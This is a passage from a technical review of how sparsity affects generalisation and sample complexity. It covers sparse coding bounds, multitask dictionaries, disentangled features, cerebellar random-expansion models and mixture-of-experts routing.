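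The sparsity level k doesn't appear in the first term, which usually dominates for large m. Dense ReLU networks have a similar bound based on the number of weights. The theorem therefore shows that sparse coding generalises even though its encoder may be unstable, but not that it needs fewer examples than a dense layer of the same size. Mehta and Gray don't know how close the bound is to the best possible one.

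Sparsity has a larger effect on how many training examples are needed before the bound applies. If every training example had the margins in the table, the theorem would require about 1.2 million examples for k = 1 and 86,000 for k = 2. Choosing k = 2 also lowers incoherence from 1 to 0.2, but this affects only the last term.

Even with enough margin, the bound can be vacuous. For handwritten digits with 784 pixels and a dictionary of 50 atoms, ns is 784 × 50 = 39,200. With 60,000 training images, the first term alone is about 2.7 before constants.

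Mehta and Gray also prove a bound without the input dimension, for which the learner must check sparsity and margin on a second, unlabelled sample. Its main terms are of order

rs√k / (μ₂ₖ(D)√m) + s√(log m / m)

In this bound, k does affect the leading rate. Reducing k from 100 active atoms to 25 halves the first term if the incoherence stays the same. The bound has a factor of √k/μ₂ₖ(D) that Maurer and Pontil's bound for reconstruction lacks. Mehta and Gray attribute this factor to the need for a stable encoder.

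They checked the margin condition on two sets of handwritten digits, USPS and MNIST, by training dictionaries of 50 to 400 atoms to distinguish the digit 4 from the others. The margin was clearly above zero once they allowed for a few more active atoms than any training code used. The condition is therefore plausible for real data, although the sample size it requires may still be large. They conjecture that the permitted movement of the dictionary should shrink in proportion to τ rather than τ², which would greatly reduce that sample size.

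### Sharing the cost of a dictionary

Learning a dictionary takes many examples, but several tasks can share the same dictionary. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2012), in *Sparse coding for multitask and transfer learning*, analyse T tasks with m examples each. Each task has a linear predictor with weight vector Dγ, where D is the shared dictionary and γ is the task's own code. The method limits the sum of the absolute values in γ to α, which favours predictors built from few atoms.

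Each task has one sparse code here, which differs from activation sparsity because the task's predictor leaves out the same atoms for every input.

For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction does, the average error over the tasks exceeds the best achievable by at most

α√(2S₁(s + 12)/(mT)) + α√(8S∞ ln(2s)/m)

plus a small term for δ. S₁ is the average squared length of the inputs. S∞ is the largest average squared projection of a task's inputs onto any one direction, averaged over the tasks. The first term is the cost of learning the dictionary, which all mT examples help to pay. The second is the cost of finding each task's code, which depends only on that task's m examples.

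With s = 100 atoms, m = 100 examples per task and α = S₁ = 1, the dictionary term is 1.5 for a single task, 0.15 for 100 tasks and 0.015 for 10,000. If the inputs are spread evenly over many more than 100 dimensions, S∞ is about 1/m and the second term is about 0.07. If they all lie along one direction, S∞ equals S₁ and the second term is about 0.65, however many tasks there are.

Sharing a dictionary gives no benefit when there are fewer tasks than atoms, because each task could then have atoms of its own. The tasks don't all have to be related, though. Combining two equally large groups that use entirely different atoms increases the bound only by an amount of order 1/√m, since no task has to use the other group's atoms.

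Using the learned dictionary on new tasks requires far more training tasks. The dictionary term becomes αs√(2πS₁/T), and more examples per task no longer reduce it, because the training tasks may be unrepresentative. With 100 atoms and α = S₁ = 1, the term falls below 1 only after about 63,000 tasks. Maurer and colleagues suspect that this dependence on s comes from their proof and that the true rate is √(s/T).

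In the synthetic experiments, inputs had 20 dimensions, and each task combined 2 of 10 atoms and had only 10 examples. The method had lower error than separate ridge regressions and two other multitask methods. It still did better than ridge regression and one of the multitask methods when its dictionary had four times as many atoms as necessary, but it quickly got worse when the dictionary had too few. Its advantage depended on the tasks being sparse, since both other multitask methods did better when tasks used more than about 60 per cent of the atoms.

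### Sparse predictors on disentangled features

*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) studies when a sparse predictor needs fewer examples. A representation is disentangled if each feature corresponds, up to scaling, to one underlying factor, such as an object's colour or position. The paper's representations are dense, so every feature can be nonzero on every input, and only the weights of each task's predictor are sparse.

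Suppose a label equals f₁, the first of two factors. If the representation is disentangled, with f₁ and f₂ as separate features, the predictor needs one nonzero weight. If the features are (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2, the label is their sum divided by √2, so the predictor needs two nonzero weights. The two representations hold the same information, and fitting a predictor by maximum likelihood without a penalty gives identical predictions on both. Limiting the predictor to one nonzero weight reduces overfitting in either case, but only the disentangled representation still allows a perfect fit.

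The saving can be large when a task depends on few factors. Suppose a task depends on 5 features out of 100. A learner restricted to sparse predictors has to choose the 5 features and fit their weights, instead of fitting all 100 weights. There are about 75 million ways to choose the features, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 18.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 100 correlated features. They made an entangled version by randomly rotating the features, then compared the lasso with ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and doesn't favour sparse predictors. With 5 useful features and 25 training examples, the lasso on disentangled features explained more than half of the variance in new labels, while the other three combinations explained almost none. The lasso needed 50 examples to reach its best accuracy on disentangled features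 and 150 on entangled ones. Ridge regression gave the same results on both representations because rotation doesn't change its penalty. The advantage of disentangled features for the lasso shrank as the number of useful features increased, up to 80 of the 100, and disappeared in every setting with enough examples.

The experiment supplies the disentangled features in advance. A separate theorem shows that sparse predictors can also help to find them. If infinitely many tasks share one representation, and each task's predictor must be as sparse as the true one, then the best representation is disentangled under certain conditions. One is that, for every factor, the tasks that don't use it together use all the others. Another is that the tasks' weights vary enough. For example, three tasks with weights (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) meet the first condition, but if they are the only tasks,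 a representation that mixes all three factors can still give each task a predictor with two nonzero weights.

In tests on images of coloured shapes with six known factors, the sparsity penalty recovered the factors even when they were strongly correlated. An alternative method that assumes independent factors did much worse under strong correlation. On miniImageNet, a benchmark of photographs with at most 25 training examples per task, predictors could leave about 30 per cent of 16,000 features unused without losing accuracy. They were not noticeably more accurate than dense predictors, so the gain in the simulation did not carry over to this benchmark.

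### Whether sparsity explains the accuracy of sparse coding

Around 2010, sparse coding gave some of the best results in image recognition. Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit (2011), in *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?*, tested whether sparsity was the reason. They compared sparse codes with plain convolution, which takes the inner product of each filter with every image patch and imposes no sparsity. Convolution was at least as accurate on the standard image datasets CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101.

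They also added noise to the CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracy for convolution, the best sparse code and the sparsest code they reported, with the share of nonzero coefficients in brackets.

| Added noise | Convolution | Best sparse code | Sparsest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Gaussian | 69.4% | 68.7% (83%) | 54.4% (11%) |
| Strong Gaussian | 60.3% | 63.5% (69%) | 59.9% (17%) |
| One random line | 48.5% | 47.0% (51%) | 31.8% (9%) |
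| One to three random lines | 35.2% | 33.5% (49%) | 15.1% (9%) |

Sparse coding helped only against strong Gaussian noise, where the best code still had 69 per cent of its coefficients active. Very sparse codes were much less accurate in most cases. Sparsity was still useful for learning the filters, as those learned with a sparsity penalty gave better results than random or handcrafted ones, even when the classifier applied them by plain convolution.

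Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, came to almost the opposite conclusion, that the choice of encoder matters more than how the dictionary is trained. They built dictionaries in several ways and combined each with several encoders. On CIFAR-10, vector quantisation, which represents each image patch by a single atom, reached 71.4 per cent accuracy in cross-validation. Keeping its dictionary but encoding the patches with sparse coding raised this to 78.7 per cent. With the same encoder, a dictionary trained by sparse coding reached 78.5 per cent, and a dictionary of randomly chosen image patches reached 76.6 per cent.

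They also tried a soft threshold, which outputs max{0, ⟨Dⱼ, x⟩ − a} for each atom and its negative. This is a ReLU layer with a shared bias a. With random patches as its weights, it reached 79.1 per cent on the test set, compared with 78.8 per cent for full sparse coding. Sparse coding's computationally intensive optimisation was therefore unnecessary on this dataset.

This doesn't show that sparsity is unnecessary, because the soft threshold also sets outputs to zero. Denil (2012) showed in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding* that soft-threshold features approximately solve a sparse coding problem with nonnegative coefficients. One step of a standard algorithm, starting from an all-zero code, gives exactly the ReLU outputs in the first table of this section. So Coates and Ng compared a rough solution with a more exact one, while Rigamonti and colleagues compared sparse codes with unpenalised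 filter outputs.

The exact sparse coding solution did better than the soft threshold when labels were scarce. On STL-10, an image collection with few labelled examples, sparse coding reached 59.0 per cent accuracy and the soft threshold 54.9 per cent. On Caltech-101, with 30 training images per class and a dictionary trained by sparse coding, the figures were 72.6 and 67.7 per cent. Adjusting the threshold for each example so that exactly 20 outputs were nonzero raised the soft threshold's accuracy to 70.1 per cent, which closed about half of the gap.

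Rigamonti and colleagues found no such benefit on Caltech-101 with 15 or 30 training images per class, so scarce labels alone don't explain the difference. The inputs also differed, since Coates and Ng encoded standard image descriptors on this dataset, while Rigamonti and colleagues filtered the pixels directly. In a follow-up, Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues again found no improvement from enforcing sparsity on convolutional features, except when they artificially introduced redundancy. That exception is consistent with sparse coding's ability to switch off an atom whose contribution another already covers, as it did with the third atom in the first example.

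## Sparse random expansion before a linear readout

Coates and Ng matched the performance of full sparse coding on CIFAR-10 with a layer of thresholded units whose weights were random image patches. Theoretical neuroscientists study a simpler version, in which the hidden weights are random numbers and only a linear readout is trained. Because training changes so little, theorists can calculate the expected error for a given task and level of sparsity, rather than only bound it.

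The model comes from work on the cerebellum by David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971. In a cat, about 7,000 input fibres feed some 200,000 granule cells, which connect to a single output neuron, the Purkinje cell. Marr and Albus proposed that the granule cells turn each input into a sparse pattern that the Purkinje cell can easily tell apart from others. Insects have a similar structure, the mushroom body, which they use to learn about odours. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues, 2023) showed that the best level of sparsity depends on the function the network has to learn.

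### Coding level

The network has n inputs and s hidden ReLU units, with independent standard Gaussian weights and a shared threshold θ. The coding level f is the average share of hidden units active on an input. Raising the threshold lowers the coding level, as larger starting biases do in the wide networks of Yang and colleagues. For inputs of length 1, a threshold of 1.28 gives a coding level of 10 per cent, and 2.33 gives 1 per cent.

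With 10,000 units and a coding level of 10 per cent, k is about 1,000 on a typical input and rarely differs from that by more than 100. Some versions of the model fix k by activating only the units with the k largest weighted sums, and set those units' outputs to 1. Dasgupta and Tosh (2020) proved in *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* that linear functions of these codes can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough. Sparsity therefore doesn't limit what a very wide network can represent, but it affects what the network can learn from a small number of examples.

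### Telling inputs apart and recognising noisy ones

At a coding level of 50 per cent, two inputs of length 1 with an inner product of 0.8 share about 80 per cent of their active units. The overlap falls to 56 per cent at a coding level of 10 per cent and to 38 per cent at 1 per cent. If the two inputs belong to different categories, less overlap makes them easier to separate. But if the second is a noisy version of the first, the readout needs the overlap to recognise it.

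Barak, Rigotti and Fusi described this trade-off in 2013, in *The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization-discrimination trade-off*. The best coding level was close to 10 per cent in all the realistic cases they analysed. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, a review of the insect mushroom body, illustrates why activity can be too sparse. A fly has about 2,000 Kenyon cells, its counterpart of granule cells. If each odour activated only one of them, the fly could encode at most 2,000 odours and would miss an odour whenever its cell failed to respond.

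A formula from Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, gives the error for random classification. The network stores m random input patterns, each with a random label of 1 or −1, and then has to label noisy copies of them. The readout weights come from a Hebbian rule, which adds up the hidden patterns (after subtracting their mean), each multiplied by its label. A noisy copy produces a signal from its own stored pattern and interference from all the others. Xie and colleagues restate the result in terms of the ratio between the two:

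error rate = ½ erfc(√(SNR/2)), where SNR = d(1 − Δ)²/m up to a constant

The function erfc is the complementary error function, so the error rate is the chance that a standard Gaussian number exceeds √SNR. Δ is the noise in the hidden layer, scaled so that 0 means no noise and 1 means that the copy is no closer to its own pattern than to any other. The effective dimension d measures how many independent directions the hidden patterns fill:

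d = 1/(1/s + Q²/n)

where Q is the share of the accidental overlap between unrelated inputs that survives in the hidden layer.

The table shows the formula's results for 10,000 inputs, 100,000 units that are either on or off, and 5,000 stored patterns. The input noise is 0.2, which corresponds to the inner product of 0.8 above.

| Coding level | Noise after expansion | Effective dimension | Error rate |
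|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 19,800 | 12.0% |
| 20% | 0.44 | 29,400 | 8.9% |
| 10% | 0.49 | 46,100 | 5.9% |
| 5% | 0.53 | 66,600 | 4.4% |
| 2% | 0.59 | 87,500 | 4.3% |
| 1% | 0.63 | 95,100 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.74 | 99,900 | 12.1% |

Sparser codes always have a higher effective dimension, which reduces interference. But once fewer than about 2 per cent of hidden units are active, making the code sparser adds little dimension and still increases the noise, so the error rises again. The optimal fraction of active units depends on the noise and the layer sizes. In simulations with 10,000 hidden units and a readout trained by least squares, Xie and colleagues found that this fraction stayed below 10 per cent for every number of patterns, noise level and input dimension they tried.

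### Why random expansion amplifies noise

In every row of the table, the hidden layer is noisier than the input. Babadi and Sompolinsky proved that random expansion amplifies noise, and that it does so more as the code becomes sparser. Random weights with a threshold push all inputs further apart, including two noisy versions of the same input. In a lecture on the work, Sompolinsky gave an example in which input noise of 0.2 grows to about 0.6 after one layer, which is close to the table's value for a coding level of 1 per cent.

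Sompolinsky reported that, with noisy inputs, the error of several kinds of linear readout levels off above zero as the hidden layer grows. In the example above, an infinitely wide layer would lower the error from 5.9 to 1.7 per cent at a coding level of 10 per cent, but only from 12.0 to 9.5 per cent at 50 per cent. The remaining error arises because the hidden patterns still reflect the smaller input space. If 100 inputs feed 1,000 units, the patterns spread into all 1,000 dimensions but vary more along 100 of them, which leaves some unrelated patterns too close together.

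Sparse codes can suppress noise if the hidden weights aren't random. When inputs fall into clusters and the weights encode those clusters, a very sparse layer reduces both noise and the excess overlap between patterns, according to Babadi and Sompolinsky. The units then respond to what the members of a cluster have in common. Learning such weights from noisy inputs is difficult, and *The self-organized learning of noisy environmental stimuli requires distinct phases of plasticity* takes this up as an open problem.

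Sparsity may also reduce the effect of noise on learning. In a model of how moths learn odours, *Biological Mechanisms for Learning* applies a Hebbian rule that strengthens a connection only when the neurons at both ends are active. Noise at both ends would strengthen the wrong connections, but a sparse layer prevents this by keeping most of its neurons silent. This benefit is specific to rules of that kind, and a sparse layer can provide it while still amplifying noise in the way Babadi and Sompolinsky found.

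### Smooth targets and the kernel's spectrum

Random classification is an unusual task because the label of one pattern gives no information about the label of any other. Many real tasks are smoother. If a small change in the position of an arm moves the hand only slightly, each example gives information about all similar positions.

Xie and colleagues analysed such tasks using the network's kernel, which measures how much the hidden patterns of two inputs overlap:

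K(x, x′) = (1/s) h(x) · h(x′)

where h(x) is the vector of hidden outputs. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the kernel splits into a sum of standard functions called spherical harmonics. These play the role of sine waves on a circle, and those of higher degree vary more quickly. Each has an eigenvalue λ that determines how easily the network learns it. If a target function contains harmonic α with coefficient c_α, the expected squared error is

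C₁ Σ_α (c_α / (C₂ + λ_α))²

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the eigenvalues and the number of examples but are the same for all harmonics. A harmonic with a large eigenvalue therefore adds little to the error.

A lower threshold makes each unit respond to a larger part of the sphere. In three dimensions, if all the weight vectors have the same length, a unit with a coding level of 30 per cent is active within 66 degrees of its preferred direction, and one with a coding level of 5 per cent only within 26 degrees. Broad responses combine easily into slowly varying functions, while narrow ones are better suited to fine detail. The table shows how the coding level affects the eigenvalues, which are given relative to the eigenvalue of a constant function. It also gives the error that the theory predicts for a very wide layer after 30 examples, if the target consists of harmonics of a single degree.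 A network that always predicted zero would have an error of 1.

| Degree | Eigenvalue, f = 5% | Eigenvalue, f = 30% | Error, f = 5% | Error, f = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.00004 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.0001 | 0.40 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.003 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.001 | 0.83 | 1.4 |

The denser layer is far better up to degree 3 and worse above it. There are only 16 harmonics of degree 3 or less, so 30 examples are enough to determine their coefficients if the network concentrates on them. The sparse layer spreads its effort over all 49 harmonics up to degree 6 and beyond, so it learns none of them well. (The error of 2.6 is extreme because the eigenvalue for degree 4 happens to be almost zero at this coding level.)

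A smooth target has most of its weight at low degrees, which favours a dense code. To fit random labels, the function must change abruptly between inputs, so much of its weight is at high degrees, which favours a sparse code. The effective dimension can't explain this difference because it depends on the hidden patterns, not on the target.

Xie and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations with 200,000 hidden units, three input variables and 30 examples. They drew random targets with an adjustable length scale, the distance the input must move before the output changes much. The best coding level was much higher for slowly varying targets than for quickly varying ones. The dependence was strongest when training examples were scarce.

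They tested coding levels only up to 50 per cent, since biological codes are rarely denser. Levels of f and 1 − f give similar results in the model because most of their eigenvalues are the same. At exactly 50 per cent, the eigenvalues of all odd degrees above 1 are zero, so such a network can't learn harmonics of those degrees, however many examples it sees.

These results do not contradict those of Awasthi and colleagues, who showed that sparse networks on Boolean inputs are close to low-degree polynomials. Their bound covers every network in a class, whatever its weights, and the dense class includes networks whose units combine to compute a parity, which has a very high degree. Random units are not arranged in this way, so the degree depends mainly on how narrowly each unit responds.

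### Odours and arm movements

Xie and colleagues modelled learning which odours signal food as a random classification task. Their network had 50 input neurons and 10,000 hidden units, each receiving only 7 inputs. It was trained on 100 odours, each randomly labelled as attractive or aversive, and then had to classify noisy versions of them. The network performed best at a coding level below 10 per cent, and recordings from fruit flies show that an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of their Kenyon cells.

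Predicting the movement of an arm is a smooth task. The inputs were the angle, velocity and applied torque at each of a model arm's two joints. A network with 20,000 hidden units had to learn from 100 examples how far the hand would move in the next 0.2 seconds. The best coding level was substantially higher than for odours. *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* reviews several studies that found dense and redundant activity in granule cells during behaviour. These recordings had seemed to contradict Marr and Albus, and the simulation offers an explanation for them.

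Two other tasks had less clear optimal coding levels. Weakly electric fish learn to cancel the sensory effects of their own electrical pulses. In a detailed model of that system, accuracy levelled off at a relatively high coding level, close to the level estimated from the cells' measured properties. For the reflex that keeps the eyes steady as the head turns, the network did well over a wide range of coding levels. The target function for this reflex has a sharp bend, which a sparse code can represent easily, but a sparse code wasn't necessary.

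### Sparse connections

A cerebellar granule cell typically receives only four inputs, so the circuit also has sparse weights. Xie and colleagues found that limiting each unit to four positive connections, balanced by overall inhibition, did not change the network's accuracy or how its best coding level depended on the task. This held only if each input neuron responded to a mixture of the task's variables. Sparse connections greatly reduced accuracy when each input neuron encoded a single variable.

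In an earlier model of the cerebellum, sparse connections explained faster learning better than sparse activity did. Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver (2017), in *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation*, compared networks with few and many connections per granule cell. Only the sparsely connected networks sped up learning, although activity was, on average, about equally sparse in both.

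Xie and colleagues concluded that the best number of connections per unit is small for all the tasks they studied. They also concluded that a large expansion helps even with few input variables if there are enough examples. The coding level was the main property that needed to change with the task. *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum* (2020) emphasises the expansion more and argues that larger expansion ratios matter most for strongly nonlinear functions. It estimates that the ratio is four times as large in the human cerebellum's hemispheres as in its central region, the vermis.

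### Experimental tests

If the coding level is well matched to the task, changing it artificially should impair performance. Xie and colleagues cite two experiments that fit this prediction. In fruit flies, disrupting the inhibition of Kenyon cells made the cells' activity denser and made the flies worse at telling odours apart. In mice, blocking the inhibition of granule cells also made activity denser, and the mice were worse at learning to blink in response to a signal.

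Both experiments increased the coding level in tasks that require discrimination, where the older theory also predicts harm. Making activity sparser during smooth movement would better distinguish the two theories. Xie and colleagues expect this to impair performance too, which a theory that always favours sparse codes would not predict.

Spanne and Jörntell (2015) had earlier gone further in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, arguing that sparse coding generally reduces the capacity to generalise. They also pointed out that silent synapses and inhibitory neurons can provide the learning speed and memory capacity usually credited to sparse coding. In Xie and colleagues' model, their claim about generalisation holds for smooth tasks but not for random classification.

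### What changes when the network learns its features

The theory of Xie and colleagues assumes infinitely many hidden units, one threshold for all of them, and test inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs. Some simplifications appear harmless, since the best coding level still depended on the task when Xie and colleagues replaced least squares with a gradual learning rule based on the output error. Varying the threshold across units might matter more, because earlier work found that it can improve performance on smooth tasks.

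For artificial networks, the most important assumption is that the hidden weights are random and fixed. Training can tune a network's units to the parts of the input that affect the output. The network's kernel then changes during training, so its sparsity no longer determines which functions are easy to learn. A trained layer and a random layer with the same coding level can generalise very differently. For example, with Babadi and Sompolinsky's clustered inputs, sparsity amplifies noise when the weights are random but reduces it when they match the clusters.

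But learning the features doesn't always help. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues (2023) compared networks that learn their features with methods that keep them fixed. Fixed features generalised better for random smooth functions on a sphere, which are much like the targets of Xie and colleagues, even in high dimensions. Feature learning produced a sparse solution that varied less smoothly than the target. Petrini and colleagues found signs of the same problem in image classification.

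In Petrini and colleagues' study, sparsity means that a trained network relies on few features across all inputs. This is closer to having few units than to activating few units at a time, so the result is not direct evidence about the best coding level. They also note that this kind of sparsity is essential when the target depends on only some directions in the input space, and harmful when the target is constant or smooth along certain directions.

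## Mixtures of experts and the statistical cost of sparse routing

A mixture of experts applies activation sparsity to whole sub-networks instead of single units. A small trained component, the router, scores K experts on each input, and the model runs only the k with the highest scores. Many large language models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, use this design to hold far more weights than they compute with on any one input. Sparsity is guaranteed on new inputs as well as training inputs, because the router always selects exactly k experts. Several papers from 2022 to 2024 argued that routing also helps a model learn from fewer examples. In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues proved that in the worst case sparse routing reduces computation without reducing the number of examples a model needs to learn.

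### Choosing k experts out of K

Let hⱼ(x) be the output of expert j, rⱼ(x) the router's score for that expert, and S(x) the set of k experts with the highest scores. The model's output is

f(x) = Σ gⱼ(x) hⱼ(x), where gⱼ(x) = exp(rⱼ(x)) / Σ exp(rᵢ(x))

and both sums run only over the experts in S(x). The weights gⱼ(x) are positive and add up to 1. Experts outside S(x) contribute exactly zero. For example, if four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k = 2, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If their outputs are 3 and −1, the model outputs about 1.92.

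Setting k = K gives a dense mixture, in which every expert runs on every input and the output changes gradually as the scores change. With k < K, a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can swap one expert for another, so the output can jump.

### A bound with the complexity of one expert

Zhao, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Generalization Error Analysis for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, derived a bound that gets smaller as fewer experts are active. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction does, the generalisation gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

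4R(H) + 2√((2k·d_N(1 + log(K/k)) + d_N log(2m) + log(4/δ)) / (2m))

R(H) is the Rademacher complexity of the class from which each expert comes, and d_N is the Natarajan dimension of the router's selections.

The Natarajan dimension extends the VC dimension to more than two labels, and here each label is a choice of k experts. A set of inputs is shattered if each input can be assigned two different choices so that, for every way of picking one of the two at each input, some router in the class makes exactly those picks. The dimension d_N is the size of the largest shattered set. With K = 2 and k = 1 it equals the VC dimension, which is n + 1 for a linear router with n-dimensional inputs and an intercept.

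The proof treats the router as a classifier and counts the patterns of expert selections it can produce on the training examples and an imaginary second sample of the same size. There are at most C(K, k)^(2d_N) × (2m)^(d_N) patterns, where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k experts out of K. The proof bounds the gap for each pattern separately, and the logarithm of the number of patterns becomes the routing term under the square root.

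The proof gets the formula above by replacing log C(K, k) with a simpler upper bound, k(1 + log(K/k)). The table compares the two for K = 64.

| Active experts k | k(1 + log(K/k)) | log C(K, k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 24.6 | 22.2 |
| 32 | 54.2 | 42.1 |
| 64 | 64.0 | 0 |

The replacement makes little difference when k is small. For a dense mixture, which has only one possible selection, the routing term should be zero, but the formula gives its largest value. The bound therefore supports preferring 2 active experts to 8, but not preferring a sparse mixture to a dense one. It also includes the complexity of only one expert, although the model has to learn K.

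### Clusters that a single expert cannot learn

Routing can help a great deal when the data fall into clusters that need different rules. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) proves this for inputs made of several patches. Each cluster has its own centre vector c and label vector v. One patch contains c, which identifies the cluster, and another contains v multiplied by the label, 1 or −1. A third, distracting patch contains another cluster's label vector with a random sign, and the rest are noise.

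Their single expert is a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same function f to every patch and sums the results. The four inputs below, which omit the noise patches and differences in strength, show why it fails.

| Label patch | Distracting patch | Centre patch | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | −v₂ | c₁ | 1 |
| −v₂ | v₁ | c₂ | −1 |
| −v₁ | v₂ | c₁ | −1 |
| v₂ | −v₁ | c₂ | 1 |

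The inputs in the top two rows differ only in their centre patch, so getting both right requires f(c₁) > f(c₂). The bottom two rows require the opposite, so at least one of the four answers must be wrong. Such conflicts arise whenever the distracting patch has the opposite sign to the label, which is half the time. If label and distracting patches have the same distribution of strengths, the error is therefore at least 1/8, regardless of the amount of data or number of filters.

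A mixture that activates one expert per input avoids the conflict because its router can use the centre patch. Chen and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds such a solution from a number of examples proportional to the dimension of a patch, and that the solution has almost no error on new data. Early in training, the router picks experts almost at random, and each expert starts to specialise in the cluster that its initial weights favour. The router then learns which experts do well on each cluster. The proof needs slightly more experts than clusters, so that every cluster gets at least one expert.

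In a test with four clusters and 16,000 training examples, a single network reached 79.5 per cent accuracy with 128 filters and 78.2 per cent with 512. A mixture of eight experts with 16 filters each reached 99.5 per cent. In one run with perfect accuracy, four experts received one cluster each and the other four received nothing. The benefit depended on the task. On the standard CIFAR-10 images, a mixture of ResNet18 networks scored 95.3 per cent and a single ResNet18 scored 95.5. When the task was to detect whether an image had been rotated, which gives the data a strong cluster structure, the mixture scored 92.6 per cent and the single network 88.2.

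This is an advantage of routing over a model that processes each patch separately and adds up the results, and it doesn't require sparsity. A dense mixture also multiplies each expert's output by a weight that depends on the whole input, so the impossibility proof doesn't apply to it either.

Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) extend this line of work to regression in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*. In their problem, each cluster's target depends on a single direction in the input space. Stochastic gradient descent can learn that direction fairly easily within one cluster, but the signal is much weaker when a single network fits all the clusters together. They prove that an ordinary network fails to detect the clusters, while a mixture divides the problem into easier parts.

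### Discarding irrelevant patches

Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Patch-level Routing in Mixture-of-Experts is Provably Sample-efficient*, proved a result about how many training examples a mixture of experts needs. They divide each image into P patches, only one of which determines the label. Each expert has its own router, which passes it only the l highest-scoring patches. An ordinary convolutional network averages over all P patches, so the useful patch contributes 1/P of the average.

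When the routers are trained before the experts, the number of examples that suffices grows as l⁸, compared with P⁸ for the ordinary network. For 16 patches and l = 2, the ratio is 8⁸, or about 17 million. If the routers and experts are trained together, the bound grows as K⁴l⁶, so doubling the number of experts, K, multiplies it by 16. This bound also assumes that the routers learn to select the useful patches, which Chowdhury and colleagues tested experimentally but did not prove.

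The measured savings were far smaller. On images assembled from 16 handwritten digits, the mixture needed 60 per cent as many examples as the ordinary network to reach 95 per cent accuracy. On photographs of faces, with a ten-layer network, it needed less than a fifth as many to recognise smiles with 86 per cent accuracy. The theorems give upper bounds on the number of examples each model needs, without matching lower bounds. Chowdhury and colleagues consider the comparison fair because both upper bounds come from the same technique.

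Every expert runs on every image in this design, so k equals K in the top-k formula. The design needs fewer examples because it removes irrelevant parts of the input. This is a different mechanism from leaving most of the experts unused, although both use a router.

### Every expert must be learned

Ghosh and colleagues asked how the number of examples depends on K and k when the model is fitted by least squares. If each expert has dₑ parameters and the router has d_g, the estimation error, which is the part of the squared error that comes from having limited data, is at most of order

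(K·dₑ + d_g) / m

up to logarithms. This holds for dense mixtures. For top-k routing, their bound has the same expert term plus a routing cost of order d_N(log m + k log(eK/k))/m. The number of active experts therefore appears only in the routing cost. With a linear router, even that dependence disappears, because the selection depends only on which of two scores is larger for each pair of experts, and a linear router can produce relatively few patterns of such comparisons.

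A model with 64 experts of 10,000 parameters each and a linear router with 100 inputs has about 646,000 parameters. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, reaching an error of 0.01 requires about 65 million examples, whether 2 experts are active or all 64. Activating only 2 cuts the experts' computation by a factor of 32.

The reason is that different inputs activate different experts. An expert that handles 1 per cent of the inputs learns from about 1 per cent of the examples, and those examples provide little information about the other experts. The dependence on width in sparse ReLU layers has the same cause.

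A lower bound shows that, in the worst case, every learning method needs more examples as the number of experts grows. Ghosh and colleagues divide m training examples equally among K linear experts, so learning the mixture amounts to K separate linear regressions with m/K examples each. With n input dimensions, one output and noise of variance σ², every estimator has an error of at least order σ²Kn/m on some mixture in the class, even when the assignment of inputs to experts is given. For n = 100 and σ² = 1, reaching an error of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 examples with one expert and 640,000 with 64.

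Sparse routing can even make learning harder. In an example with two constant experts and inputs between 0 and 1, the router's first weight is ½ + ¼θ² sin(x/θ), where θ is a trainable parameter. If θ is small, the weight oscillates rapidly but stays close to ½, so the output of the dense mixture barely changes and is easy to learn. With k = 1, the model switches from one expert to the other at every oscillation. Because θ can be arbitrarily small, no number of examples is enough to learn the resulting class. This is why the top-k bound has to assume a finite Natarajan dimension.

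These are worst-case results. The lower bound depends on the groups having unrelated targets, and experts with much in common could need less data. Both bounds also measure error at the training inputs, against the noise-free target, so applying them to new inputs requires a further argument. The experiments by Ghosh and colleagues confirm roughly how the error falls with m. They don't test how it depends on K or k, because they used only four experts, didn't vary K, and had routers that put almost all the weight on one expert.

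### Why the two bounds disagree

The two analyses differ partly in what they measure. Zhao and colleagues bound the generalisation gap, which shrinks as 1/√m, while Ghosh and colleagues bound the estimation error under squared loss, which can shrink as 1/m. But that difference doesn't explain why one bound includes all K experts and the other includes the complexity of only one expert.

For a fixed pattern of selections, the weights on the experts still differ from input to input, but the proof by Zhao and colleagues replaces them with a single set of weights for all inputs. The best match to random signs then puts all the weight on one expert, so the complexity of the mixture equals that of an individual expert. When the weights vary, each expert can instead match the signs on its own share of the inputs.

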